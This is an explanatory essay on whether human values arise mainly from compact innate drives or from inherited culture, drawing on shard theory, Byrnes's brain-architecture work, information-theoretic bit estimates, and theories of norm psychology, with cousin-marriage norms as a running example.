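# How Much of Human Values Comes from Culture Rather Than Innate Drives

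## Innate drives, culture and the claim that values have a compact source

A value is a lasting disposition to treat something as good, bad, required or forbidden, and it shows in a person's choices and judgments. Philosophers, psychologists and anthropologists have long argued about where values come from. Genes build a brain that finds some things pleasant and others painful from birth, other people pass on language, beliefs and rules, and chance events shape each person differently. In recent years the argument has reached AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Some alignment researchers hold that, intricate as adult values look, they grow from a small and fairly simple source, which engineers might copy without listing the values. The rival view is that most of the content comes from inherited culture, so the source is far larger.

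### A view of cousin marriage

A young woman in Pakistan would probably find it normal to marry her cousin. *Consanguineous marriages and their association with women's reproductive health and fertility behavior* reports that 63.6% of the women in a 2017–18 survey there had married a relative, compared with 63.0% in 1990–91. Sweden's parliament, however, voted to ban marriages between cousins from 1 July 2026. The Riksdag's notice *Marriage between cousins and other close relatives to be prohibited* gives the purpose as countering honour-based oppression and violence. About a billion people live in societies that favour marriage between relatives, according to an estimate in *Assessing the Current Public Knowledge, Attitudes, and Perceptions Regarding Consanguineous Marriages*.

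Genes do contribute something here. Many scholars accept the Westermarck hypothesis, that children who grow up together later feel indifference or aversion to sex with one another. Part of the evidence comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where children grew up in communal peer groups. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* re-examines 14 marriages within such groups and notes that 12 of the couples had shared a group only after the age of three. However, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that years spent living with a same-sex sibling affected disgust and moral judgment, but found no such pattern for years with an opposite-sex sibling. That is an odd result if the aversion is a safeguard against inbreeding, though the sample was small. If the hypothesis is right, the aversion comes from growing up together and not from being cousins,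 so an unrelated foster brother would arouse it and a cousin from another town would not.

People learn from others whether a cousin is a good match or a forbidden one. Some societies recommend marriage with the child of a mother's brother and forbid it with the child of a mother's sister, although the two are equally close kin. Opinion can also change faster than genes could. *Drivers of Cousin Marriage among British Pakistanis* cites estimates that marriages between cousins made up 3.5% of middle-class and 4.5% of aristocratic marriages in mid-nineteenth-century England, and under 1% of marriages a hundred years later. (Smaller families may explain some of the fall, since people with few cousins have few to marry.) The law depends even more on chance. Norway banned cousin marriage in 2024, citing children's health as well as forced marriage (Library of Congress, 2024). Denmark's government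 circulated a similar bill, but it lapsed when a general election was called in February 2026, according to *Proposal to ban marriages between cousins and other relatives* (2025) on the official portal New to Denmark. It would be strange to explain this difference between Norway and Denmark by their people's genes, or even by their values.

Her own experience also matters, such as whether she likes the cousin or whether a child in the family has fallen ill. But culture affects how she interprets even this. In *Quantifying the Levels of Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice*, a survey of Saudi adults, 51 of 69 single respondents mentioned inherited disease when explaining why they would rather not marry a relative. A person must have learned a little genetics from others to see a sick nephew as a reason against cousin marriage.

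A norm is a rule about proper conduct that members of a group follow and enforce on one another, such as the expectation that a Pakistani daughter will marry within the family. Culture is all the information that people learn from other people, including norms, language, beliefs and institutions such as marriage law. An innate drive is a genetically specified source of reward or aversion in the brain, such as hunger. The generator of values is everything needed to produce a person's values: innate drives, the learning process, culture and individual experience.

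### Shard theory and the two-part brain

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the best-known version of the compact-source claim in 2022 and called it shard theory. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* retells their example of a baby who likes juice. When the baby tastes juice, a hard-wired circuit produces a reward, which strengthens whatever the baby's brain was computing just before. So the baby learns to grab a pouch within reach, then to move around in search of one, then to keep track of where one might be. Each strengthened habit of thought is a "shard", active only in some contexts. According to the theory, an adult's values are a combination of many shards, with no single goal governing them all.

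In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope described two kinds of learning behind this. In self-supervised learning, the brain keeps predicting its next sensations and corrects itself when it is wrong. In reinforcement learning, simple reward circuits strengthen some behaviours and weaken others, and cues that reliably come before a reward become rewarding too. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) describes an experiment in which rats learned that a visual cue preceded sugar water. The researchers then made sugar repellent by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness, but the rats still pressed a lever that produced the cue and no food, because they had come to want the cue for itself. If this kind of learning is repeated over a childhood, a few drives can give rise to many ends. As Pope put it, "very complicated values can derive from very simple underlying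 value formation processes".

Pope thinks newborns have some innate mental structure. On the AXRP podcast, he described rats that had learned to flee a device that sprayed painfully salty water into their mouths. When experimenters injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer. Neither culture nor any past reward had taught them to want it. Pope and Steven Byrnes both think the rats' genes had set up a predictor of the taste of salt. In their account, each rat's brain linked that predictor to the sprayer during its life, and the salt deficiency then made the sprayer attractive instead of aversive.

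Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) gives a reason to think that genes must work in this roundabout way. Its premise is that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out more or less randomly wired and learns its concepts from experience. Nobody could therefore know before birth which neurons will come to represent "death" or "family" or "higher status than me". Genes can attach a reaction only to signals whose location is fixed in advance, such as those from the retina, so they might wire up a detector for cute faces but not one that links thoughts about death to fear. To the objection that each concept tends to settle in roughly the same place in everyone, Turner replies that people blind from birth care about others even though their brains develop a very different layout.

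A reviewer of the essay objected that evolution built a good deal of control circuitry before the cortex existed. The newer regions learn to predict the body's internal signals, among other things, and this connects them to the older circuits. For example, just thinking of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon triggers a bodily fear response. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this and asked for evidence that the connection extends to abstract concepts. In 2022 he put the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events at 4%, then 8%, then 3%. He raised it to 30% in October 2024, after the discovery of gradient routing, a way of training a neural network so that chosen regions learn chosen things. The modest version of the argument still holds, since genes do not contain the concept of a cousin and so cannot contain a preference about cousins.

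Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, finds the same division in the brain's anatomy. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), part of a series on brain-like AI, he assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume to a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and produces useless outputs until it learns. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which is specified directly by genes and sends out the rewards. Because a mouse's visual cortex has to learn what it sees, the mouse also has a second, innate visual system that lets it run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is probably a bird. Squirrels and humans have roughly similar Learning Subsystems, and on this view squirrels end up burying nuts because their Steering Subsystem differs from ours. Byrnes holds that every motivation comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem.

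It is unclear how compact such a source would be. Pope and Turner describe crude or simple circuits, but Byrnes allows that the circuitry behind the social drives may be "a frightfully complicated mess". According to an essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk, he proposes that the brain has perhaps hundreds to thousands of "Thought Assessors", learned predictors that each tie the contents of thought to one innate signal. The essay also cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The source could be small compared with an adult's values and still be a very large system to reverse-engineer.

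### Why alignment researchers care

Pope argues for copying the generator by analogy with painting. A camera reproduces the colours of a canvas more exactly than any copyist, but a person who repaints the picture also reproduces, at least roughly, the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, which nobody thought to specify. Pope worries about the parts of human values that nobody has noticed and therefore nobody would write down, and he thinks the best chance of getting them into a machine is to rerun the process that made them. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, replied that the camera gives finer control over whatever one can measure. Pope agrees, but his concern is with what can't be measured. He also thinks current practice is already close to the human process, since developers train language models first to predict text and then, more briefly, with rewards, so his own projects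 did not try to simulate a childhood.

Byrnes is more pessimistic. He argues that an AI needs some drives, such as curiosity, to become intelligent, but doesn't need sympathy or guilt. He cites high-functioning sociopaths as proof that a capable mind can do without much of either. He therefore expects developers to leave the social drives out by default, and nobody yet knows how the brain implements them. He sees the compactness of the source as a reason to look for the circuits, but not as a guarantee that anyone will find them in time.

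### The cultural challenge

Pope calls only the process simple. He attributes differences in people's values to their "within-lifetime training data", which shard theory does not count as part of the simple core. But a child's data consist largely of what other people praise, forbid, joke about and tell stories about. The source of values may be small if these data are excluded, but the definition of the generator above requires including them, so the source's size depends on how much of the data is needed to produce those values.

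In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that values are "primarily socially constructed" and exist mostly as webs of association among words. He borrows much of his picture of the brain from Byrnes and shard theory. In his account, innate rewards are strong when a person is hungry or in danger. Once those needs are met, as they mostly are in rich countries, the rewards become sparse and leave a great deal undecided. People then fall back on their learned sense of what they *should* do, which comes largely from culture. The cortex can also send signals into the reward system, so that a verbal ideal becomes rewarding in itself and only loosely tied to any drive. Millidge calls the account speculative. He argues from brain architecture and does not measure how much of anyone's values comes from culture or from innate drives.

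Byrnes's position seems to contradict Millidge's, but Millidge can accept nearly all of it. Byrnes points out that if you tell someone they ought to put pebbles in their ears, they will ask why, and if you give a reason, they will ask why again. The answers eventually have to reach something the listener already finds motivating, and for ethics he thinks that is the social instincts. But suppose people have an innate reward for others' approval. That one drive could motivate them to follow almost any rule their community cared about, whether it forbade marrying cousins or required pebbles in the ears. The motivation would then be innate and compact, while the content would come from culture and could be as long as the culture made it. People may also have innate mechanisms for absorbing culture. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, discusses proposed learning biases and emotional mechanisms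 that let people acquire their culture's values quickly.

Millidge concludes that an AI system that learns from human language should form human-like concepts of value, because people form theirs from much the same material. He finds this hopeful, but thinks it is harder to make the system care about those concepts.

### Three meanings of "a large part"

The claim that culture is a large part of human values can be about information, differences or necessity. As a claim about information, it means that culture takes up most of the bits in the shortest full specification of whatever generates human values. The number of bits in that specification is called the generator's description length. As a claim about differences, it means that culture explains most of why one person's values differ from another's. As a claim about necessity, it means that human values would not form without culture.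 Any one of these claims can be true while another is false.

If everyone in a village has learned the same code of marriage, gifts and mourning, the code explains none of the differences among the villagers, even if it would fill many pages. If one villager minds a breach more than her neighbour does, the cause is temperament or private history. If a second village has the same code except for the rule on marrying cousins, culture explains the whole difference between the villages on that question, but the difference is only one bit of information, whether such marriages are allowed or forbidden.

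Rigoli and Lennon describe an experiment in which children needed the influence of others to value something, but needed little information from them. Children aged three to five received a plastic disc after each correct response in a task, but the discs did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to earn them. Afterwards, receiving discs did improve their performance. Rigoli and Lennon's interpretation is that the children inferred that their peers wanted the discs and came to want them too. The peers had conveyed little more than that the discs were worth having.

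So a good study of one meaning may be no evidence about another. Filan raised twin studies with Pope as a problem for shard theory, because twins who grow up apart often turn out alike, perhaps even in how often they go to church. Pope answered that he expects genes to account for about half of most such differences between people by acting through the reward circuits. Some people may find awe more rewarding than others do, for example. This dispute is about differences within a population. Heritability is the share of those differences that is associated with genetic differences. In the first village, it could be very high for how strict people are about the code, even though every clause of the code came from culture.

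Surveys and economic games that compare societies also concern differences, but between groups, and studies of migrants and adoptees help to separate the effects of ancestry from those of surroundings. Historical change helps to separate them too, as when the English turned away from cousin marriage within a century, too quickly for genetic change to explain it. Questions about information require estimates of how much a genome can hold, how much people learn from one another, and how far either can be compressed. Ethnographies help with these estimates because they show how many separate rules a society maintains. The necessity of culture is the hardest to test, because raising children without it would be unethical. Researchers instead rely on experiments on how children take up norms and on the rare groups that had to start again with little.

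An engineer who wanted to rebuild the generator would care most about information and necessity, because they determine what has to go into the machine. The differences affect whose values the machine ends up with.

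## How many bits genes and culture can contribute

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Theorists define an object's exact description length, K, as the number of bits in the shortest computer program that prints the object and then stops. A short program can print a million zeros in a loop, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) proves that no procedure can compute K for every object. Any program that prints an object sets an upper limit on its K, but we usually can't rule out a shorter program. Every figure for the bits that genes or culture contribute is therefore an estimate or a limit.

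Conditional description length is the number of additional bits a program needs to produce something when it already has access to another object. For example, Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* estimates that the roughly 12 billion bits in a person's two sets of chromosomes compress to about 4.6 billion on their own, but to under 120 million if the decompressor already has a reference human genome. The reference contains what people have in common, so only the differences need to be recorded.

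### Dividing the source of values

Let V be a person's values, D the innate drives and learning process, and C the culture the person grew up with. Then, apart from small terms,

K(V) ≤ K(D) + K(C|D) + K(V|D,C).

K(D) is the length of a full specification of the drives and the learning process. K(C|D) is the number of extra bits needed to specify the culture once D is known, so any part of culture that follows from human nature adds no bits. K(V|D,C) covers whatever drives and culture leave open, such as a quarrel with a particular cousin, an illness in the family or an accident of brain growth. The formula holds because one way to print V is to print D, use D to print C, and then use both to print V. The small terms cover the instructions that join the programs for these three steps and mark where each one ends.

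The sum is only an upper limit, because a person's culture includes information that has no bearing on values, such as bus timetables and dumpling recipes, and a shorter program could leave it out. So evidence that a culture is large doesn't show that values take many bits to specify. Better evidence of a large cultural contribution would be a large K(V|D), the number of bits in a person's values that the drives and learning process leave unspecified, provided that most of those bits came from other people rather than private experience.

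Shard theorists call D simple, but a small K(D) does not make K(V) small. *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that the data that train a person's values have a very high description length.

### The genetic ceiling

DNA is written in four chemical letters, so each letter holds at most two bits. *The complete sequence of a human genome* reports 3.055 billion letters without the Y chromosome, which adds about 62 million. The total is about 3.1 billion letters, which hold at most about 6.2 billion bits (775 megabytes). People carry two copies of the genome, but the second mostly repeats the first.

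Very little of this can concern values. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, discusses a comparison of 240 mammal genomes, which found that natural selection has preserved at least 11.6% of human DNA, or 332 million letters out of 2.85 billion. At two bits each, those letters hold 83 megabytes, and they also have to build the liver, the immune system and the rest of the body. (The comparison may miss some DNA that became useful only recently.)

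The hypothalamus is the part of the brain that matters most for drives. In *Book review: The heart of the brain*, Byrnes suggests, with low confidence, that reasonably complete pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for the human hypothalamus would run to a few thousand lines. Three thousand lines of forty characters, at eight bits a character, come to about a million bits, or 120 kilobytes. This is probably too low for K(D), because pseudocode leaves out how cells carry out each instruction, and the brainstem and the learning algorithms would need more lines. Even a hundred times as much would fit easily into the preserved DNA.

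The size of the genome limits how many separate, arbitrary drives people can have, though it doesn't limit the size of the brain in the same way. A single rule, that every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, can wire up a grid of any size. But the LessWrong discussion *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* points out that a particular innate connection needs its own DNA if it doesn't follow from a general rule, and about 25,000 genes must serve the whole body.

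### The genomic bottleneck

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) compared the genome's capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with more than a thousand connections. Identifying the target of one connection among that many neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing 100 trillion connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, which Zador rounds up to six orders of magnitude. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genome to list them all. A mammal's genome can hold only rules for wiring, a constraint Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

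Zador used the bottleneck to argue for innateness. In his view, most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules that evolution has compressed into the genome, and learning builds on top of them. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Rats innately tend to map any space they explore, although the content of each map comes from experience.

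The gap between genome and wiring also doesn't measure what culture contributes. A mouse's wiring exceeds what its genome could list too, and mice have almost no culture. Sights, smells and chance can fill the gap without any help from parents. Much of the exact wiring may not matter. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains how a description can separate the meaningful information in an object from accidental noise, and a full list of connections would include both.

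Later experiments tested how much innate ability can pass through such a bottleneck. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) began with an artificial neural network that had 636,010 adjustable numbers and could learn to recognise handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. They gave it a "genome", a much smaller network that takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They alternated between training the large network and fitting the small one to the result. A genome of 1,973 numbers, 322 times smaller than the large network, produced a network that got 94% of digits right before any further training. When the genome was 1,038 times smaller than the large network, accuracy before further training was still 79%.

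The results were more mixed when the task changed. The genome for digits gave no advantage on pictures of clothing, and the network learned somewhat more slowly than from a random start. The researchers then compressed a network that sorted photographs into categories such as aeroplanes and cats, and used it as a starting point for reading house numbers. Carrying over the first two layers through the genome helped more than copying them directly. Carrying over the last two layers slowed learning because they contained features specific to the old categories.

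Values may work similarly. A genome can store whatever helps in generation after generation, such as a taste for sugar or perhaps a concern for others' approval, but a built-in rule about cousins would handicap a child whose society had the opposite rule. This is only an analogy, and Shuvaev and colleagues let what one generation learned alter the next generation's genome, which biological evolution can't do. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that heavily compressed networks could also match directly trained ones on two memory tasks, and suggests that the difficulty of a task and the complexity of the network may be partly independent. A rich set of innate behaviours could therefore need only a fairly short specification.

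### A megabyte and a half of language

Nobody has measured a whole culture in bits, but *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates how much an English-speaking adult has learned about the language. For each part of the language, it measures the information learned as the reduction in a learner's uncertainty.

| Part of language | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
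|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sound sequences of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is that people learn nearly 2,000 bits about their language a day for 18 years. This assumes a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms, each of which takes about 10 bits for its sounds. To estimate what people know about word frequency, they asked 251 people which of two words was more common. The participants were right 76.6% of the time, about as often as they would be if they sorted words into four levels of frequency, which takes two bits a word. For grammar, the researchers took 111 varied textbook sentences and counted the ways of grouping the words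 in each. Picking the right grouping for all 111 takes only 697 bits, which is strange given how much of the argument over innateness in language has been about grammar.

Word meanings make up 96% of the total. Mollica and Piantadosi treat the meaning of a word as a small region in a space of 300 dimensions. Someone who learns "accordion" narrows the whole space to that region, though they may still be unsure whether a concertina counts. This takes about one bit per dimension, so each word takes about 300 bits. Their formula seems to omit a square, and correcting it would double the figure, but they wanted only the order of magnitude. They get their lower bound of 553,809 bits by assuming instead, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor did, that people are born with all 40,000 concepts and have to learn only which word goes with which concept.

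These bits describe part of C, and much of that part has nothing to do with V. A Swede and a Finn could share all their values while using different words for them, so the sound sequences and their pairings with concepts add almost nothing to values. Meanings are more relevant, since nobody can disapprove of usury or dishonour without some idea of what they are. If one word in a hundred were like these, their meanings would come to 120,000 bits. That proportion is only an illustration, and a person can also understand a society's idea of honour and despise it. On the other hand, Mollica and Piantadosi leave out pragmatics, the knowledge of how to use language in context, which includes a good deal of tact and politeness.

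Capacity alone doesn't show whether genes or culture contribute more. The language estimate is about 0.2% of the genome's 6.2 billion bits, and about 2% of what the preserved DNA could hold. But Byrnes's guess for the innate circuitry in the hypothalamus comes to a million bits, and one language would take about twelve times that. The answer depends on how much of the genome concerns drives and how much of culture concerns values, and both figures are very uncertain.

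### A thousand norms

Suppose a society has a thousand norms, and each could have taken any of eight forms with equal probability. Picking one form out of eight takes three bits, since 2³ = 8, so the whole set takes 3,000 bits. Now suppose an innate bias gives one form of each norm a probability of 0.65 and the other seven 0.05 each. An efficient code gives likely outcomes short labels and unlikely ones long labels, and the ideal length for an outcome of probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. The favoured form then costs 0.62 bits and each of the others 4.32, so the average is

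0.65 × 0.62 + 7 × 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 1.92 bits.

The thousand norms now need about 1,920 bits, or an average of about 1.92 bits each. This average is called the Shannon entropy. In Bédard's example of a race between eight horses, unequal odds reduce the average number of bits needed to report the winner from three to two.

In the example, 65% of the norms take the form that human nature favours, but this bias removes only 36% of the information, because each exception takes many bits to record. A society that adopted an unfavoured form every time would need about 4,320 bits to describe its norms, more than if there were no bias. So a culture can look broadly familiar to an outsider and still contain a lot that the outsider couldn't have guessed.

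However, real norms don't vary independently. If they came in bundles of ten, so that one choice about kinship settled ten rules about marriage, inheritance and mourning, the 3,000 bits would shrink to 300. Anthropologists who list a society's rules one by one may therefore overstate how much information those rules contain.

The 3,000 bits in the example cover choosing forms from a menu, but not describing the menu itself. As Grünwald and Vitányi point out, a source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however long and complicated each message is. If Turner is right that genes can't refer to learned concepts such as "cousin", then genes can't contain the menu, and people have to get the content of each norm from one another. At thirty words a norm and ten bits a word, stating the thousand norms would take 300,000 bits, a hundred times as many as choosing them,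 and the reader would still have to know what the words mean.

### Bits and importance

Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of sending messages, so a count of bits doesn't measure how much each bit matters to people. Whether to seek or avoid pain is one bit, and reversing it would ruin a person's life. Giving every English word a new sound would change about 400,000 bits but hardly anything people care about. Drives could therefore be a tiny fraction of the information in human values and still be the part where a mistake would do the most harm. Mistakes in some cultural bits would also do great harm, such as whether the law lets one person own another.

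The number of bits needed also depends on what "values" means. Describing the particular norms of a society, down to which cousins may marry, requires including all the exceptions. An AI that arranged marriages in Lahore would need that much detail. A short list might be enough for broad concerns, such as looking after children and returning favours, and some moral themes do recur across very different societies. The more error you accept, the fewer bits you need. But even the short list may require more bits than it seems to, because the word "fairness" is enough only for a reader who has already learned what people count as fair, and that knowledge takes bits too.

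The biggest doubt about the cultural share is the size of K(C|D). If people with the same drives would invent much the same norms whenever they faced the same climate, crops and neighbours, culture would add little beyond a description of those circumstances, many of which a machine could observe for itself. The LessWrong page *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* extends this reasoning to unlimited processing power, with which one could simulate people from their genome and study them until their values were clear. The description length of those values would then be at most about the size of the genome. However, this bound leaves out history and social context, which are the subject of the cultural challenge. *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* goes further and allows that a few bits might be enough with infinite computing power, because simple physical laws ultimately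 generated all the training data.

Both arguments are possible because K ignores how long a program takes to run. A program that worked out a society's norms on cousin marriage by simulating ten thousand years of village life might be short, but nobody could use it. It would also need extra bits to pick out the actual history, in which Norway passed a ban and an election stopped Denmark's bill. With realistic limits on computing, a builder would have to store the results of history or get them from people who already know them. The amount to store depends on how much chance shaped those results. If isolated groups would settle on nearly the same norms, K(C|D) is small no matter how many rules each society has.

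## Theories of how people come to hold local norms

Every child has to acquire the norms of the society they are born into. A girl in Lahore could know what her relatives think about cousin marriage and still not care, so a theory has to explain both how people learn a local rule and why they come to care about it. Norm psychology is the set of mental capacities people use to detect, adopt and enforce the norms around them. Researchers disagree about how much of it is innate, and about whether it is a special capacity or a by-product of other things the brain does.

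### Learning a rule and wanting to keep it

The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich coined the term "norm psychology" in 2006. Heyes (2024) reports in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that most researchers who think norm psychology is innate still work within their framework. In that framework, norm psychology has two main parts. An acquisition mechanism runs automatically from early childhood, picks up signs in people's behaviour that a norm exists, and infers what the norm requires. An execution mechanism then stores the rule in a kind of database, motivates the person to obey it, detects when someone breaks it, and motivates the person to punish them.

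Suppose a small boy sees his grandmother frown when a guest takes bread with his left hand. The boy has to work out that she was frowning about the hand, not the bread or the guest, and that the rule applies to him too. Once he has stored the rule, he uses his right hand and gets annoyed with a cousin who doesn't. Sripada and Stich assume that anger, contempt and disgust drive the urge to punish. People also feel these emotions about other things, so they don't have to propose a special emotion for norms.

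Sripada and Stich hold that people obey norms as ends in themselves, even when they have nothing to gain. The usual example is leaving a tip in a restaurant you will never visit again. In their model, the motive to obey can also outlast a person's belief in the rule, because explicit reasoning is partly separate from the mechanism that produces the motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) cites research suggesting that people may need self-control to break a norm they have internalised, such as keeping promises, though the details are unclear.

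Heyes complains that nobody has explained what a mental rule is. The clearest examples of rules are written or spoken sentences, but few people could say how much eye contact to make with their boss, so it is odd to think of that norm as a sentence stored in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several alternatives. Colombo proposes that the brain stores a map of which actions bring rewards in which settings. Westra and Andrews suggest that some norms may arise only from people's repeated interactions, without being stored in anyone's head.

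### Fixed rules, menus and biases

Sripada also distinguishes three ways genes might influence the content of norms. The simplest is that genes specify a rule outright, such as a ban on sex between siblings. Other people would then contribute nothing to the rule's content, and it should be much the same everywhere.

Alternatively, genes might supply a set of moral parameters, and a child's surroundings would determine how each one is set. This idea comes from linguistics, where some theorists think children are born with a universal grammar and only have to learn details such as whether their language puts the verb before the object. Ten moral parameters with two settings each would allow 1,024 different codes, but a child would need only ten bits of information from other people to learn the local one.

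Finally, genes might contain no rules and just make some rules easier to learn than others. Rotten meat disgusts people, so they would notice, remember and pass on a rule against eating it more readily than a rule against eating fresh bread. Over many generations, even a slight bias in each learner could spread the rule to almost every society without it being innate in anyone.

Actual norms fit biases best. Heyes notes that most societies forbid killing and assault and encourage people to share and return favours, but differ widely in how much violence against women and outsiders they tolerate and how much help they expect from people in different roles. A fixed rule against harm would have trouble explaining these exceptions, and a menu would need settings for all of them. A menu that mentioned cousins or outsiders would also face Turner's objection about learned concepts, which biases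 avoid because they need only reactions such as disgust at a smell.

Sripada and Stich's proposed mechanism for acquiring norms includes biases that make certain ideas more attractive and others that affect whom people learn from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy singles out a conformity bias, which leads people to adopt whatever most of their community does, and a prestige bias, which leads them to copy people of high rank. Neither favours any particular rule. A child with a strong prestige bias could grow up to admire either fasting or feasting, depending on what the high-ranking people around them did.

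### Is the capacity itself learned?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues think that culture changed human genes. In their account, our ancestors became good enough at learning from one another to accumulate norms. Someone who was slow to learn the local rules would then have been a worse partner in hunting, raising children or dealing with enemies. Over many generations, natural selection favoured people who were good at learning and following rules. On this view, people inherit a specialised capacity for learning norms but learn the norms themselves from others.

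Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, agrees that the content of norms is learned and that norms were crucial to human cooperation. But she doubts that humans genetically inherit any mental mechanisms specifically for norms. In her account, much normative behaviour comes from general learning processes that humans share with many other animals. The specialised part is explicit thinking about norms, which lets a person state a rule, question it or argue that it covers a new case. Heyes thinks that children construct this ability by interacting with other people, using their general ability to reason and their understanding of other minds. She calls the ability a cognitive gadget. Reading is another specialised skill that people learn from others rather than inherit genetically.

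The case for an inherited capacity rests on four observations, none of them decisive: norms exist in every society, they matter a great deal, children pick them up early, and people follow them for their own sake. Cooking is also universal, but children have to learn it. The importance of norms shows that a specialised capacity would have been useful, but useful capacities don't always evolve. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet breaks the rules of a game, but by that age other people have been correcting them for years. Finally, the rats described earlier came to want a cue for its own sake. If ordinary learning can do that to a rat, perhaps enough praise can make a rule feel binding to a child.

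These objections don't show that the gadget account is right, and Heyes says her aim is to make the two theories testable against each other, which nobody has been doing systematically. She proposes a "poverty-wealth scheme". The name recalls an old argument in psychology, that an ability is probably innate if it develops in children whose experience was too poor for them to have learned it. Children differ in how often adults correct them, explain rules to them and ask them for reasons. It would favour Henrich's theory if children who get little of this become just as good at learning new norms, at about the same age. If their ability lags but catches up when adults give them more practice, the result would favour Heyes's.

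Evidence on whether the brain treats norms differently from other information would also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that people remember information about norms better than other information about behaviour. Henrich's theory predicts this, but adults may have learned that forgetting a norm gets them into trouble, so the same result in very young children would be more convincing. Comparing societies could also help, because if the capacity is a cultural product, societies might differ in how their members think about rules, not only in which rules they have.

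The two theories predict different outcomes for a generation that grew up without adults to teach it norms. If Henrich is right, the children would still have minds built for norms and would probably soon have rules of their own. If Heyes is right, they would lack part of the ability to think about rules as well as the rules themselves, and that ability might take several generations to rebuild.

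### A drive for approval

In 2025 Byrnes proposed an innate drive called Approval Reward, which he uses to explain how people come to hold norms without any mechanism specific to norms. It makes people feel good when someone they like or admire thinks of them with good feelings, and bad when that person thinks of them with bad feelings. He treats it as a companion to Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant.

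Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) uses the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob's friends love wine, so when he talks about it, they look pleased, which he finds rewarding. Later, just imagining their reaction gives him a weaker version of the same reward. He begins to think of himself as someone who knows about wine, and he takes pride in that even when he is alone. People can also imagine an audience they could never meet, and Byrnes mentions some who care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character. Imagined approval could explain the tip in the restaurant without a separate motive to obey norms.

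Byrnes's theory explains why people don't adopt every norm they come across. He observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore or flout the norms of 40-year-olds. He thinks people who pride themselves on defying convention are usually following norms too, but ones they picked up from different heroes.

It is harder to explain why people punish those who break norms. A reader objected that punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see it as a sign of valuing honesty, and nobody could learn that before anyone had started punishing. Byrnes answered that the anger starts with ordinary conflicts. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each is making the other's evening worse, and they may get angry. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry about things they dislike. After that, a woman who admires an honest friend can show that she too cares about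 honesty by getting angry at a liar. The reader found this plausible, but Byrnes hasn't worked out how the brain decides who is a friend and who is an enemy.

Byrnes also needs to explain how genes could attach a reward to something as abstract as a friend's good opinion. The *Notes* suggest that the brain innately detects other people by their faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. The rest would depend on learned associations between people and feelings. Neuroscientists have not identified the groups of neurons he thinks are responsible, and he describes parts of the theory as speculative.

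Approval Reward would be the kind of all-purpose drive discussed earlier, since the norms people adopt would depend on whom they admire. In the comments on his post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he grants that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who spent his whole life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would probably have had quite different goals.

But innate and private tastes also affect which norms people take up. Bob might love the taste of wine before he knows anyone else who does. He would then probably admire people who share his enthusiasm and take pride in being like them. Byrnes calls this route "desire-first", in contrast to the "person-first" route through Bob's friends, and he isn't sure how it works in the brain. He explains his own scrupulous honesty this way, as growing out of a dislike of feeling confused. So two people with the same neighbours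 could end up with different values because their tastes drew them to different norms among those neighbours.

### Values as learned concepts

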